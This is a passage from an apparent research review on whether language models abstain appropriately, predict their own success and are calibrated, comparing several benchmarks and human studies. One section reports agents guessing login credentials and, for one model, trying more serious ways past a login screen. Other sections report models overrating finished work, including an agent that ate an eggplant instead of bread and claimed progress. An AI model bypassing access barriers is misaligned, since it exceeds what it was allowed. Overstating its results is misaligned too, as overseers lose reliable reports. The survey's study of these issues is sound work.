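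Qwen3-8B almost never abstained on competition mathematics or the GPQA science exam, as the Countdown analysis would suggest. The GPQA result is weaker evidence, because guessing can raise the score on a multiple-choice exam.

Guan and colleagues state that untrained models never abstain by default, but the Countdown rows contradict this. Qwen3-8B abstains in 14% of its responses and Qwen3-14B in 8%. For Qwen3-8B, abstentions make up about a third of the responses without a correct answer.

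The researchers do not explain the mismatch. Perhaps the prompts here invited abstention for Countdown and Sudoku but not for AIME and GPQA, which would fit the zeros in the last two rows. The researchers may also have changed how they counted abstentions. In training, they looked for set phrases such as "Sorry, I can't solve the problem", and a looser or stricter test would give a different count.

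The paper has other slips. The Sudoku counts imply futile rates of 80% and 62%, but the published rates are 89% and 80%. The sample Countdown puzzle in the appendix has a target of 151, but its "golden answer" equals 125.

This doesn't reverse the main finding, since failed attempts outnumber abstentions in every row. But on the two puzzles there are only about two to four failed attempts per abstention, so the claim that models never abstain by default needs replication before anyone relies on it.

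### Questions that have no answer

A larger body of work tests whether models abstain when a question has no answer. AbstentionBench (2025), the collection of 20 datasets mentioned earlier, is a standard resource. According to *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026), the benchmark's main result is that mainstream models often fail to abstain on unanswerable questions in many settings. *Abstain-R1* also introduces its own test of about 2,900 questions, drawn partly from AbstentionBench.

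Larger models are not reliably better at abstaining from questions they cannot answer. Liang and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to abstain, and it was competitive on unanswerable questions with DeepSeek-R1, which is hundreds of times larger.

The questions in their test are clear but can't be answered, because a condition is missing, a premise is false, or nobody knows the relevant fact. In one example, a positive number x satisfies cos(arctan x) = x, and the task is to find x² + y. A capable model can work out that x² is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. But the question never defines y, so a model that gives a number for the sum has made up a value for y. A good response would point out the omission.

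To respond well here, a model has to find the flaw in the question, which is a different skill from recognising its own limits.

The rewards that Liang and colleagues used in training show how different the two skills are. On answerable questions, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and "I don't know" −1. Correct formatting could earn a separate point in each case. These rewards discourage a model from dismissing answerable questions as unanswerable. But they also score giving up on a hard, answerable problem lower than getting it wrong, which is the opposite of what the Countdown experiment requires.

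Agents face a similar situation when they receive a task without the means to do it. The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's report on the models' abilities and risks, describes some computer-use tasks that opened on a login screen but came without a password. In a separate test of this situation, every Claude model Anthropic tested tried to guess the login details in every run. Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious ways to get past the login in around 20% of runs.

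A sensible assistant would have reported that it had no password. Anthropic found that some of its training tasks had rewarded the guessing, so this behaviour is at least partly learned. The test counted only what the models did at the login screen, and some may have admitted afterwards that they could not log in. These runs are therefore clearer evidence of persistence on a blocked task than of false claims of success.

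### Factual questions

Current models abstain on factual questions, in some cases often. Much of the recent evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of questions on 41 topics that models must answer from memory. Graders mark each response as correct, incorrect or an abstention. The net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, which is the error-penalty scheme with λ = 1.

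Anthropic reports a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. The score limits how often the model can have been wrong. If w is the share of wrong answers, the share of right answers is 0.57 + w, and the share of abstentions is

1 − (0.57 + w) − w = 0.43 − 2w.

The number of abstentions can't be negative, so Mythos 5.1 got at most 21.5% of the questions wrong. If it got 10% wrong, for example, it got 67% right and abstained on 23%.

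Mythos 5 had a slightly higher net score than its successor, Mythos 5.1, though the difference was within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 abstained less and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Since the net scores are nearly equal, it must have given about one extra wrong answer for every extra right one.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad an error is. Suppose the newer model makes ten more attempts and gets five of them right. It gains five points for the right answers and loses five for the wrong ones if λ = 1, or 15 if λ = 3. Someone might prefer the newer model if they can check its answers, but would be better off with the older one if they have to trust them.

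Anthropic's results are harder to compare with others because it used the public part of the benchmark, and public questions can end up in training data. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), the testing company behind the benchmark, released version 1.1, which drops the public questions and those that had become too easy, adds new questions, and corrects ambiguous ones. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

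Gemini 4 Carbon, an unreleased Google model, has a reported error rate of 4.2% on version 1.1, the lowest published for any model that answers at least 45% of the questions correctly (Voss, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*). The 45% condition excludes models that get a low rate mainly by abstaining.

Hallucination rates can count wrong answers as a share of all questions, of attempted questions, or of questions the model did not answer correctly. Whichever definition applies here, Carbon gave wrong answers to at most 4.2% of all the questions. If it answered 60% correctly, for example, it must have abstained on more than a third of the questions.

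That is very different from the Countdown results and from Llama 3.1 70B's 4% abstention rate on the trivia questions of Kumaran and colleagues.

These results don't establish that models recognize the limits of their knowledge better than the limits of their reasoning, because the comparison changes the models as well as the task. The puzzle results come from open-weight models of 2025, while the lowest error rates on facts come from leading commercial models of 2026. The task could plausibly explain the difference, since a model that can't recall a date has little left to try, whereas a model working on a puzzle can always try another combination. Running the current models on Countdown, with and without the invitation to abstain, would help separate the two explanations.

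Some work has no answer key from which to calculate an error rate. Teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on research problems before Anthropic released it in November 2026. Anthropic calls the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" in the system card, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The model tended to overrate small variations on existing work. It misjudged how good an idea was rather than whether it could finish a task, but a user without expertise would find either mistake equally hard to detect.

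Invented answers also continue to reach people who do not check them. According to Voss, a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, attorneys submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations, and the sanctions exceeded $110,000. Lawyers' use of AI and courts' vigilance may both have grown, so the rise doesn't mean that models invent citations more often than before.

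## Can models predict whether they will succeed?

If a model could predict which Countdown puzzles it would fail, it could skip them and report that it had. Researchers ask models for confidence estimates before, during or after an attempt.

The two most detailed studies of this kind both use programming tasks. Barkan and colleagues (December 2025) tested models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since superseded all of these. Studies of models from mid-2026 onwards are smaller or cover other kinds of work, but they give some idea of which older results still hold.

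### Before the work begins

In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They asked each model to estimate its chance of solving each task in a single attempt, and separately had it attempt the task.

Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most were still better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, giving somewhat higher estimates to the ones they solved.

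Barkan and colleagues found that more capable models predicted their own success better only in the Claude family. They ranked the models in each family by average score on four benchmarks. Among Claude models, the overconfidence gap shrank with every step up in capability, and AUROC tended to rise. The Llama and GPT models showed no trend in either measure. The Claude models had more room to improve, though, since most of them had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

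A shrinking gap is also weak evidence of better self-knowledge. If a model predicts 80% for every task, its gap falls from 50 points to 30 when its success rate rises from 30% to 50%, even though its estimates haven't changed. The rise in AUROC is stronger evidence, because a constant estimate would not produce one.

Something close to that constant estimate appears in a study from October 2026. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to predict their success on command-line tasks such as configuring a service or fixing a code repository. GLM-5.2 is one of the strongest open-weight models on such tasks. Qwen3.5-9B is a small model that can run on a consumer device, and Tmax-9B is the same model with further training on command-line work. Each model attempted each task 32 times. (The predictions below are the success rate plus the published overconfidence gap.)

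| Model | Success, easier benchmark | Predicted | Success, harder benchmark | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

On the easier benchmark, the success rates span 31 points but the predictions span only nine. All three models predicted that they would solve roughly four tasks in five, so GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident mainly because it solved the most tasks. The extra training that produced Tmax-9B raised its success rate by 13 points and slightly lowered its average prediction. On the harder benchmark, all three models' predictions fell slightly less than their success rates did.

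A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, estimated its chance of success badly on one task and sensibly on another. On the first, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On the second, Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times. Suvarna and colleagues chose these tasks as illustrations, so the tasks don't show which case is more typical.

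The average gap was even wider in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it believed it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. It estimated its chance of success at 61.7% on average but resolved 10.3%.

Some of this gap arises because the model chose the problems. If its estimates are noisy, the conjectures it rates above 50% will include many that it happened to overrate. An average over all open conjectures in the field might therefore show a smaller gap. But anyone who lets a model choose its own projects will see the same effect.

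The differences between the model's estimates also did little to improve their accuracy. Their Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.351. Giving every conjecture the same 61.7% chance of success would have scored about 0.357, and giving every one a 10% chance would have scored 0.092.

### Learning from failed jobs

Overconfidence would matter less if models corrected it after a few failures. To test whether they do, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. Each contract paid a dollar for a correct solution and cost a dollar for a wrong one. The model estimated its chance of success, then chose whether to accept. If it accepted, it submitted a solution and learned the result and its running profit. All of this stayed in the conversation for later offers.

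Each sequence had nine contracts, each either solvable or unsolvable for the model, and the researchers ran all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences once. Half of the contracts were therefore within the model's ability, and the ninth was no harder on average than the first, so any change in behaviour had to come from experience.

Suppose a model accepts a share *a* of the solvable contracts and a share *b* of the unsolvable ones. Its expected profit per contract, in dollars, is

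0.5*a* − 0.5*b*.

A model that predicted its successes and failures perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract. Accepting every contract or accepting at random would earn nothing on average.

GPT-4.1 kept accepting most contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more selective and was accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth one. Its profit rose, but its AUROC did not.

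A model can earn more without getting better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. If it accepts 95% of solvable contracts and 88% of unsolvable ones, it earns 3.5 cents per contract. With a stricter cut-off on the same estimates, it might accept 60% of solvable contracts and 40% of unsolvable ones, and earn 10 cents. This works only if the model can already partly tell the two apart, since a model that was only guessing would earn nothing at any cut-off.

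The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, mostly because they declined more contracts. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. After nine contracts, several smaller models were worse than at the start at distinguishing contracts they would complete from ones they would fail.

After this experience, every model's average estimate was still above 50%. Many of the larger models accepted far less often but lowered their estimates only a little, which looks more like growing caution about risk than a corrected view of their ability.

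Eight earlier contracts should have been enough to shift a confident estimate. A model with a true success rate of 80% would fail at least four jobs out of eight only about 6% of the time, so a model that accepted all eight and failed half had good reason to lower its estimate. More selective models had less evidence, because they got no results for the contracts they declined.

### While the work is under way

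Longer tasks give a model more evidence about how it is doing. The third experiment by Barkan and colleagues used 499 repairs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs and other issues reported in real software projects. After every tool call, agents estimated their chance of success. The agents were told that the researchers were judging the accuracy of these estimates and not the repairs.

For most of the ten models (counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two), the estimates did not improve as the agents learned more about each problem, though the researchers had expected them to. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. The reasoning models predicted success no better than the others, and some did worse.

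As they worked, most of the OpenAI models got better at separating repairs that would succeed from those that would fail. The Sonnet models improved at first and then fell below their starting point. Their confidence initially rose faster on repairs they would complete than on repairs they would fail, which widened the difference in confidence between the two. But their confidence on the failures kept rising, and the difference closed again. Several Sonnet models regained some of their ability to tell successes from failures when the researchers asked for a final estimate after the models had submitted their work.

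Kaddour and colleagues studied the same question without interrupting the working agent. They gave its record to a second agent built on the same model and asked for the first agent's probability of success. The 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 107 lines of code across four files. Some assessors saw only the task and the existing code. Others saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the agent's work, or the finished change. None could run the code.

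| Model | Actual success | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The models' estimates of their success fell steadily during the work, which Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". Judged by the averages alone, this looks like an improvement. The gap between GPT-5.2-Codex's estimated and actual success rates shrank from 32 points to 12, and Claude Opus 4.5's estimate ended up below its actual success rate.

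The drop in confidence was of little practical use because it occurred on both successful and failed attempts. Average confidence in the two groups stayed within about five points of each other throughout. Stopping the agent whenever its confidence dropped would therefore have ended successful attempts as well as failed ones. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence dropped more on tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on tasks it failed (38 points).

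Kaddour and colleagues describe the doubt as uninformative for all three models, but the evidence for this is weaker for Gemini 3 Pro. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first and second checks and stayed there. With only 22 successes to compare, chance could explain both this rise and the lack of one in the other two models.

The falling estimates seem to conflict with the rising ones that Barkan and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet models, but differences between the experiments could explain this. The Sonnet agents were judging their own work as they did it, while the assessors were reading a record of work they had not done. The assessors were also told to look for signs of confusion, which may itself have lowered their estimates. Their confidence might have recovered so sharply at the end because a finished change leaves out the false starts that an unfinished record contains.

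Newer models are still too optimistic partway through a task, at least in simulated homes. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 household tasks such as finding and eating bread. The models saw the room through a simulated camera and chose one action at a time. Before each action, they reported which task requirements were already met and which they expected to be met by the end. The researchers sometimes made an action fail without an error message, for example by having the agent drop what it was holding.

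In the later part of the tasks, all eight models overestimated how much they had completed, by 11 to 22 percentage points. Their forecasts of the outcome stayed the same from one report to the next 87.5% of the time, and nine in ten of those unchanged forecasts were of complete success. When the models revised a forecast, the new one was usually more accurate.

Some of the models' optimism came from not checking what had happened. In one run, a model that was supposed to eat bread picked up and ate an eggplant instead, then reported with 96% confidence that it had made progress.

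### After the work is finished

Models were overconfident even when reviewing their finished programming work, although having the answer available should make success easier to judge than to predict. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, average confidence after the work exceeded the actual success rate by 34 to 55 points. GPT-5.2-Codex was slightly more confident after the work than before it, and Claude Opus 4.5 was only slightly less confident.

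The assessors who saw the finished change also discriminated slightly worse than those who had seen only the task.

| Model | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

This result is surprising, but the evidence for it is weak. The 95% confidence intervals for GPT-5.2-Codex run from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and none of the three differences is statistically significant. The earlier estimate did better for all three models, which Kaddour and colleagues find suggestive. But if there were no real difference, three independent comparisons would all favour the earlier estimate one time in eight. These comparisons weren't independent, because the models worked on the same 100 tasks.

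Still, the researchers' explanation is plausible. A finished change can look convincing and draw attention away from what made the task hard. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The assessor who saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, noting that the solution depended on an exact internal name that would be hard to know without a reference. The assessor who saw the finished code found its logic sound and estimated 82%, but the code failed. Instructions to search for bugs lowered such estimates but did not remove the overconfidence.

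Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether models favour their own work. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro both rated GPT's changes higher than Gemini's. GPT gave its own changes an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's changes 91% and its own 72%. All four averages were too high, but both models may have been responding to a real difference in quality, since GPT's changes succeeded more often over the full set of tasks.

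Looking back helped more in the simulated homes, where Yang and colleagues found that all eight models judged the outcome more accurately after a task than before it. This is probably because the evidence was easier to read. An agent can see whether the bread is still on the floor, whereas Kaddour's assessors had to work out from a program's text whether it would pass tests they could not run. The models still tended to overestimate what they had completed, and they remained overconfident because their confidence rose along with their accuracy.

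The models' confidence also did not consistently get better at separating right judgements from wrong ones. Between the forecast and the final review, AUROC rose for five models and fell for three. It ranged from 0.69 to 0.87, well above the programming results, but the two sets of figures measure different things, because in the household tasks a model that correctly reported a failure counted as right.

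In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, then score their finished work from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored themselves about 20 points above their hidden-test results. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, giving scores in the mid-90s to some programs that passed fewer than half of the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually scored itself too low, typically by more than 10 points.

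Opus 5 had almost no room to overrate itself, since its programs passed about 97% of the tests. When it did badly, it also overrated itself. On one especially hard program, the source code of the PHP programming language, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both guessed that they had scored around 70%, but their true scores were 7% and 14.5%. The question was also vague, because the agents had to say how well they had done without being told that the score meant the share of tests passed.

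The results for question answering are mixed. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of how models answer questions using tools, reports 123 answers to which GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence. Their average confidence was 98.5%, but 83% were correct. The model's rare lower ratings may have been useful warnings. When the relevant evidence was harder to find, it gave five answers a confidence between 60% and 89%, and only one was correct. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels.

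Newer generations of models also show signs of better calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that the expected calibration error of Claude Sonnet fell from 17 points in version 4 to 11 in version 4.5 and 10 in version 4.6. The error of Google's Gemini Pro fell from 20 points in version 2.5 to 9 in version 3.1. But recent models are not always well calibrated. The small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an error of 34 points, the highest of these models.

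### How people compare

People are often overconfident too, so a gap between predicted and actual success does not by itself distinguish models from people. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people and chatbots on five tasks. In one, participants guessed what 20 quick sketches showed. In another, they answered 22 trivia questions by choosing whether the true number was higher or lower than a given one. They predicted their score after a short practice round and estimated it again at the end, without having seen the answers.

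| Task and player | Correct | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20): people | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| Sketches: ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Sketches: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (22): people | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| Trivia: GPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Trivia: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Trivia: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
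| Trivia: Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

The contrast is sharpest for the sketches. People and ChatGPT-4 had almost the same ability and made almost the same prediction beforehand. After the game, people lowered their estimate slightly, making it more accurate, while ChatGPT-4 raised its estimate by nearly three sketches. Gemini 1.5 Flash recognised fewer than one sketch in 20 but estimated afterwards that it had recognised 14.

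Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from how a task feels, such as struggling to come up with an answer, and that models have no such experience. The anchoring that Kaddour and colleagues describe could also produce this pattern. The conversation available to the model contains 20 definite guesses, with no indication of which ones are bad.

In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the study, Bittel wrote that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations. The results were more mixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates moved closer to its true score in both of its tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet underestimated its trivia score, then corrected part of the error. People's estimates were less accurate after the trivia than before it. They estimated 9.7 correct answers out of 22, although flipping a coin would average 11.

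Overall, people were no better than the models at judging themselves. Cash and colleagues compared how far each group's estimated scores were from its actual scores. Of 24 comparisons, the models were closer in 13, people were closer in seven, and four were ties. Asking one chatbot a question 100 times is also different from asking 100 people, because the chatbot tends to give similar answers. All of these models are now well out of date.

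Psychologists have found that people tend to underrate themselves on easy tasks and overrate themselves on hard ones. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on questions of varying difficulty and found that their confidence changed less with difficulty than people's does. These three models are also long superseded, but Suvarna and colleagues found a similar pattern more recently. The models they tested lowered their predictions on the harder benchmark by less than their success rate fell.

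Xu and colleagues told a model to answer as an expert or a layman, or as a person of a particular race, gender or age. Its confidence shifted in line with stereotypes, but its accuracy stayed the same. At least part of its confidence must therefore have come from the role described in the prompt.

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) compared 18 models with 36 high-school students, doctoral students and engineers on a wide range of abilities that it calls "awareness". The best model slightly outscored all three groups overall. On metacognition, which includes matching confidence to accuracy, even the lowest-scoring group of people scored 18% higher than the median model. On self-awareness, which includes knowing the limits of one's knowledge, the lowest-scoring group scored 51% higher than the median model. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest include GPT-5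 and Claude Opus 4.1.

The 51% difference is a poor measure of how well models know their limits. In the comparison with people, Li and colleagues appear to base the self-awareness score on only two tasks. One is recognising one's own writing, where they fixed the human score at 100% after a pilot test. In the other, the player gets a difficult question and is then asked whether they know how to solve it. They score by answering correctly and saying yes, or by answering wrongly and saying no.

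That second task is easier for someone who knows very little. Its questions come from GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which are meant to challenge experts. A high-school student who gets 5% of them right can score 95% by always predicting failure. A model that gets half of them right would score only 50% with the same strategy, and to do better it has to predict which questions it will get right.

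Long programming tasks would make a fairer test, because skilled people and models can both do them but neither can be sure of succeeding. Barkan and colleagues did not test people and noted that doing so on long coding tasks would be expensive. Their results show that the models were overconfident, but not whether a programmer facing the same repairs would have predicted better.

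## Is the error systematic or could it be noise?

Nearly all the models discussed so far predicted more success than they achieved. They could share a *bias* that makes their estimates too high on almost any set of tasks. Or their estimates could be *noisy*, too high on some tasks and too low on others, and look overconfident mainly because researchers tested them on hard tasks. Subtracting a fixed amount, such as 15 points, can correct estimates that are consistently too high by that amount, but not errors that go in both directions.

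Noise should average out over a set with as many easy tasks as hard ones, and it should make different models err in different directions. Bias should push most errors in the same direction, and it should persist when the tasks or models change and when models get feedback on past results.

### The sixfold ratio

On Countdown, Qwen3-32B made overconfident attempts in 20% of cases and abstained needlessly in 3.4%, a ratio of about six to one. Guan and colleagues conclude from this that models systematically overestimate their ability and are not just randomly uncertain.

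As with any such ratio, much depends on the mix of puzzles. The same two percentages imply very different error rates for different shares of unsolvable puzzles:

| Share of puzzles unsolvable | Unsolvable puzzles attempted | Solvable puzzles abstained on |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 5.7% |
| 60% | 33% | 8.5% |
| 80% | 25% | 17% |
| 85.5% | 23% | 23% |

In the last row, the model is equally prone to both errors, but the ratio is still six to one. The real share of unsolvable puzzles was probably much lower, since the smaller Qwen3-8B solved 60% of a similar set. The two error rates also differed on the hardest puzzles, where the model attempted about 70% of those it usually failed and abstained on about 10% of those it usually solved.

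Simple noise can't produce that 70% if the model attempts only the puzzles it thinks it will probably solve. Suppose its estimates of its success rate are as likely to be too low as too high. If its true success rate on a puzzle is below one half, any estimate above one half is too high, which happens at most half of the time. The model would therefore attempt no more than half of such puzzles.

But the model may have followed a different rule for when to answer. Nobody told it how a wrong answer would be penalized, so it could have correctly estimated its chance of success at 30% and answered anyway. The chance of success at which models choose to attempt a task varies with the setting. When Barkan and colleagues offered even bets on programming jobs, every model was risk-averse and accepted only at better than even odds.

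The ratio therefore shows that Qwen3-32B abstained too rarely on this test, if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. Nobody asked the model for its estimates, so the ratio doesn't show whether they were too high.

### How noise can look like overconfidence

Psychologists had a similar dispute about people. Since the 1970s, they had found that people were overconfident on hard sets of general-knowledge questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the *hard–easy effect*. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) reanalysed three studies and showed that the same judgements could look overconfident or underconfident, depending on the method of analysis. It then reproduced both patterns with a mathematical model that added random error to people's true judgements.

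A small example shows how an unbiased judge can look biased. Suppose a language model faces 100 hard tasks, each with a 20% success rate, and 100 easy ones, each with an 80% success rate. It can't always tell them apart, and it mistakes a quarter of each kind for the other. Of the 100 tasks that look easy, 75 are easy and 25 are hard, so its success rate on them is

0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%.

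On the 100 tasks that look hard, its success rate is 35%. If the model gives exactly these two estimates, it is perfectly calibrated. Yet its average estimate for the hard tasks is

0.25 × 65% + 0.75 × 35% = 42.5%,

which is 22.5 points too high. For the easy tasks it is 57.5%, or 22.5 points too low.

A researcher who used only the hard tasks would find a large overconfidence gap. Many benchmarks favor hard tasks, because a test that every model passes can't be used to compare them. The company behind AA-Omniscience, for instance, dropped questions that had become too easy. A model is usually given one task at a time, and it isn't told that the easy ones are missing.

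In studies of people, the choice of questions had a large effect on measured overconfidence. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, reviewed 130 sets of results on questions with two possible answers. In 35 of them, researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world. Average confidence was 73% on both the random questions and the rest. But people got 72% of the random questions right and only 64% of the others, so they were overconfident by one percentage point on the random questions and nine on the others.

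The other questions were harder on average, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. Among sets on which people got about 65% right, overconfidence was 5 points for random questions and 10 points for the others. Juslin and colleagues suggest that quiz writers favour surprising facts, on which sensible guesses fail.

They also describe two ways that measurement can create a hard–easy effect. The first is that the scale has limits. On a task with a 95% success rate, an estimate can be at most 5 points too high but up to 95 points too low, so random errors pull the average estimate down. The second is luck in the results. Suppose someone has a true success rate of 75% on each of four tests and estimates 75% every time, but scores 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%. They will look underconfident on the two "easy" tests and overconfident on the two "hard" ones, although all four are equally difficult.

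When Juslin and colleagues corrected their own data for both problems, most of the effect disappeared. Before the correction, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for every point that accuracy rose. Afterwards it fell by 0.20 points, which was too little to distinguish from zero.

Merkle, in *The Disutility of the Hard-Easy Effect in Choice Confidence*, shows why the effect is so common. Let *d* be the share of questions a judge gets right on a test and *f* the judge's average confidence, so that the overconfidence gap is *f* − *d*. Across a series of tests,

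cov(*d*, *f* − *d*) = cov(*d*, *f*) − var(*d*).

If this covariance is negative, overconfidence falls as accuracy rises, which is the hard–easy effect. The covariance is always negative when average confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. Merkle finds that almost every realistic judge shows the effect, even one whose confidence on each question exactly matches the chance of being right. Finding the effect therefore doesn't show whether a judge is biased.

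Juslin and colleagues proposed a stricter test, in which clear evidence of bias would be overconfidence at most levels of difficulty, including on easy questions, where noise predicts underconfidence. They found no study of randomly drawn questions in which people got more than 75% right and were significantly overconfident. In their view, the studies others had cited as evidence of bias, such as Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, had used difficult questions and so mostly found the hard–easy effect again.

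But noise didn't explain all of the overconfidence. Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997) developed a method for separating bias from random error, and found clear overconfidence beyond what random error predicted. Harvey (1997) concluded that some overconfidence remained even with better-chosen questions, and objected that people who blamed random error were using "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain.

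### Easy tasks as a test of bias

Language models show the hard–easy effect too. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Overall, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school entrance exam, which were hard for them, but all except the small Llama 3.1 8B were underconfident on the easy science and reading questions.

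These question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test in which every question is of the same kind. The model gets a person's sex and an age they have already reached. It guesses how old the person will be at death and gives its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supply the true probability that the guess is within each range, so luck in the results can't create a false hard–easy effect.

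With a margin of one year, the models averaged 34.2% confidence when their true chance of success was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they averaged 80.5% confidence when their true chance was 92.0%. If confidence changes linearly between those results, the models switch from overconfident to underconfident at a success rate of about 66%. Their confidence rose with their chance of success but not by enough, much as Xu and colleagues had found with similar models.

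Across all of LifeEval, the five reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence and had a 54.2% chance of being right, so their overestimates and underestimates cancelled almost exactly. The six chat models averaged 66.5% confidence but had a 52.8% chance of being right, which suggests a bias toward overconfidence as well as a weak response to difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 was the extreme case, with an average confidence of about 80% that hardly changed with difficulty.

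Command-line tasks provide stronger evidence of bias. Suvarna and colleagues averaged five estimates for each task, which removes much of the random variation in a model's answers. On the easier benchmark, Tmax-9B predicted a success rate of 77% but achieved 55%. Noise that only pulled estimates towards the middle of the scale would have left its average about right, because 55% is already close to the middle. GLM-5.2 predicted 86% and achieved 73%, whereas the same noise would have made it underconfident.

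Only a small part of this overconfidence comes from adjusting too little for difficulty. On the harder benchmark, GLM-5.2's success rate was 10.5 points lower and its average prediction was about 8.5 points lower. If that pattern continued on easier tasks, its prediction would reach 100% while it was still failing about one attempt in ten, so it would never reach the crossover that LifeEval found. Two benchmarks are weak evidence for that projection, though.

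Some of GLM-5.2's gap may come from the test conditions. The models made their predictions from only a description of the task, without being told which *harness* (the software that passes a model's commands to the computer) they would use. In a separate comparison of four harnesses on the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2's success rate ranged from 73% to 84%, and the best result is close to its prediction. That explanation doesn't work for Tmax-9B, whose best result was 58%.

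### Errors in the same direction

Kaddour and colleagues also found that errors leaned toward overconfidence when they asked models to judge software repairs. With results pooled across all three models and all the ways of asking, 62% of the predictions for failed repairs put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the predictions for successful repairs put it below 30%.

This comparison is not fully independent of the average gap, because the models' predictions barely distinguished successes from failures. The two figures therefore mostly reflect how common high and low predictions were overall. Still, noise centred on even odds would have produced about as many low predictions as high ones, and noise centred on the actual success rates of 22% to 35% would have produced more low ones.

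The three models also tended to be wrong on the same repairs. In 87% of cases, they agreed beforehand on whether a repair would succeed, counting any estimate above 50% as a forecast of success. Three coin flips would match 25% of the time. Only 13% of the models' shared forecasts were right. This is lower than any single model's success rate, perhaps because a shared forecast of success counted as right only if all three models' repairs succeeded.

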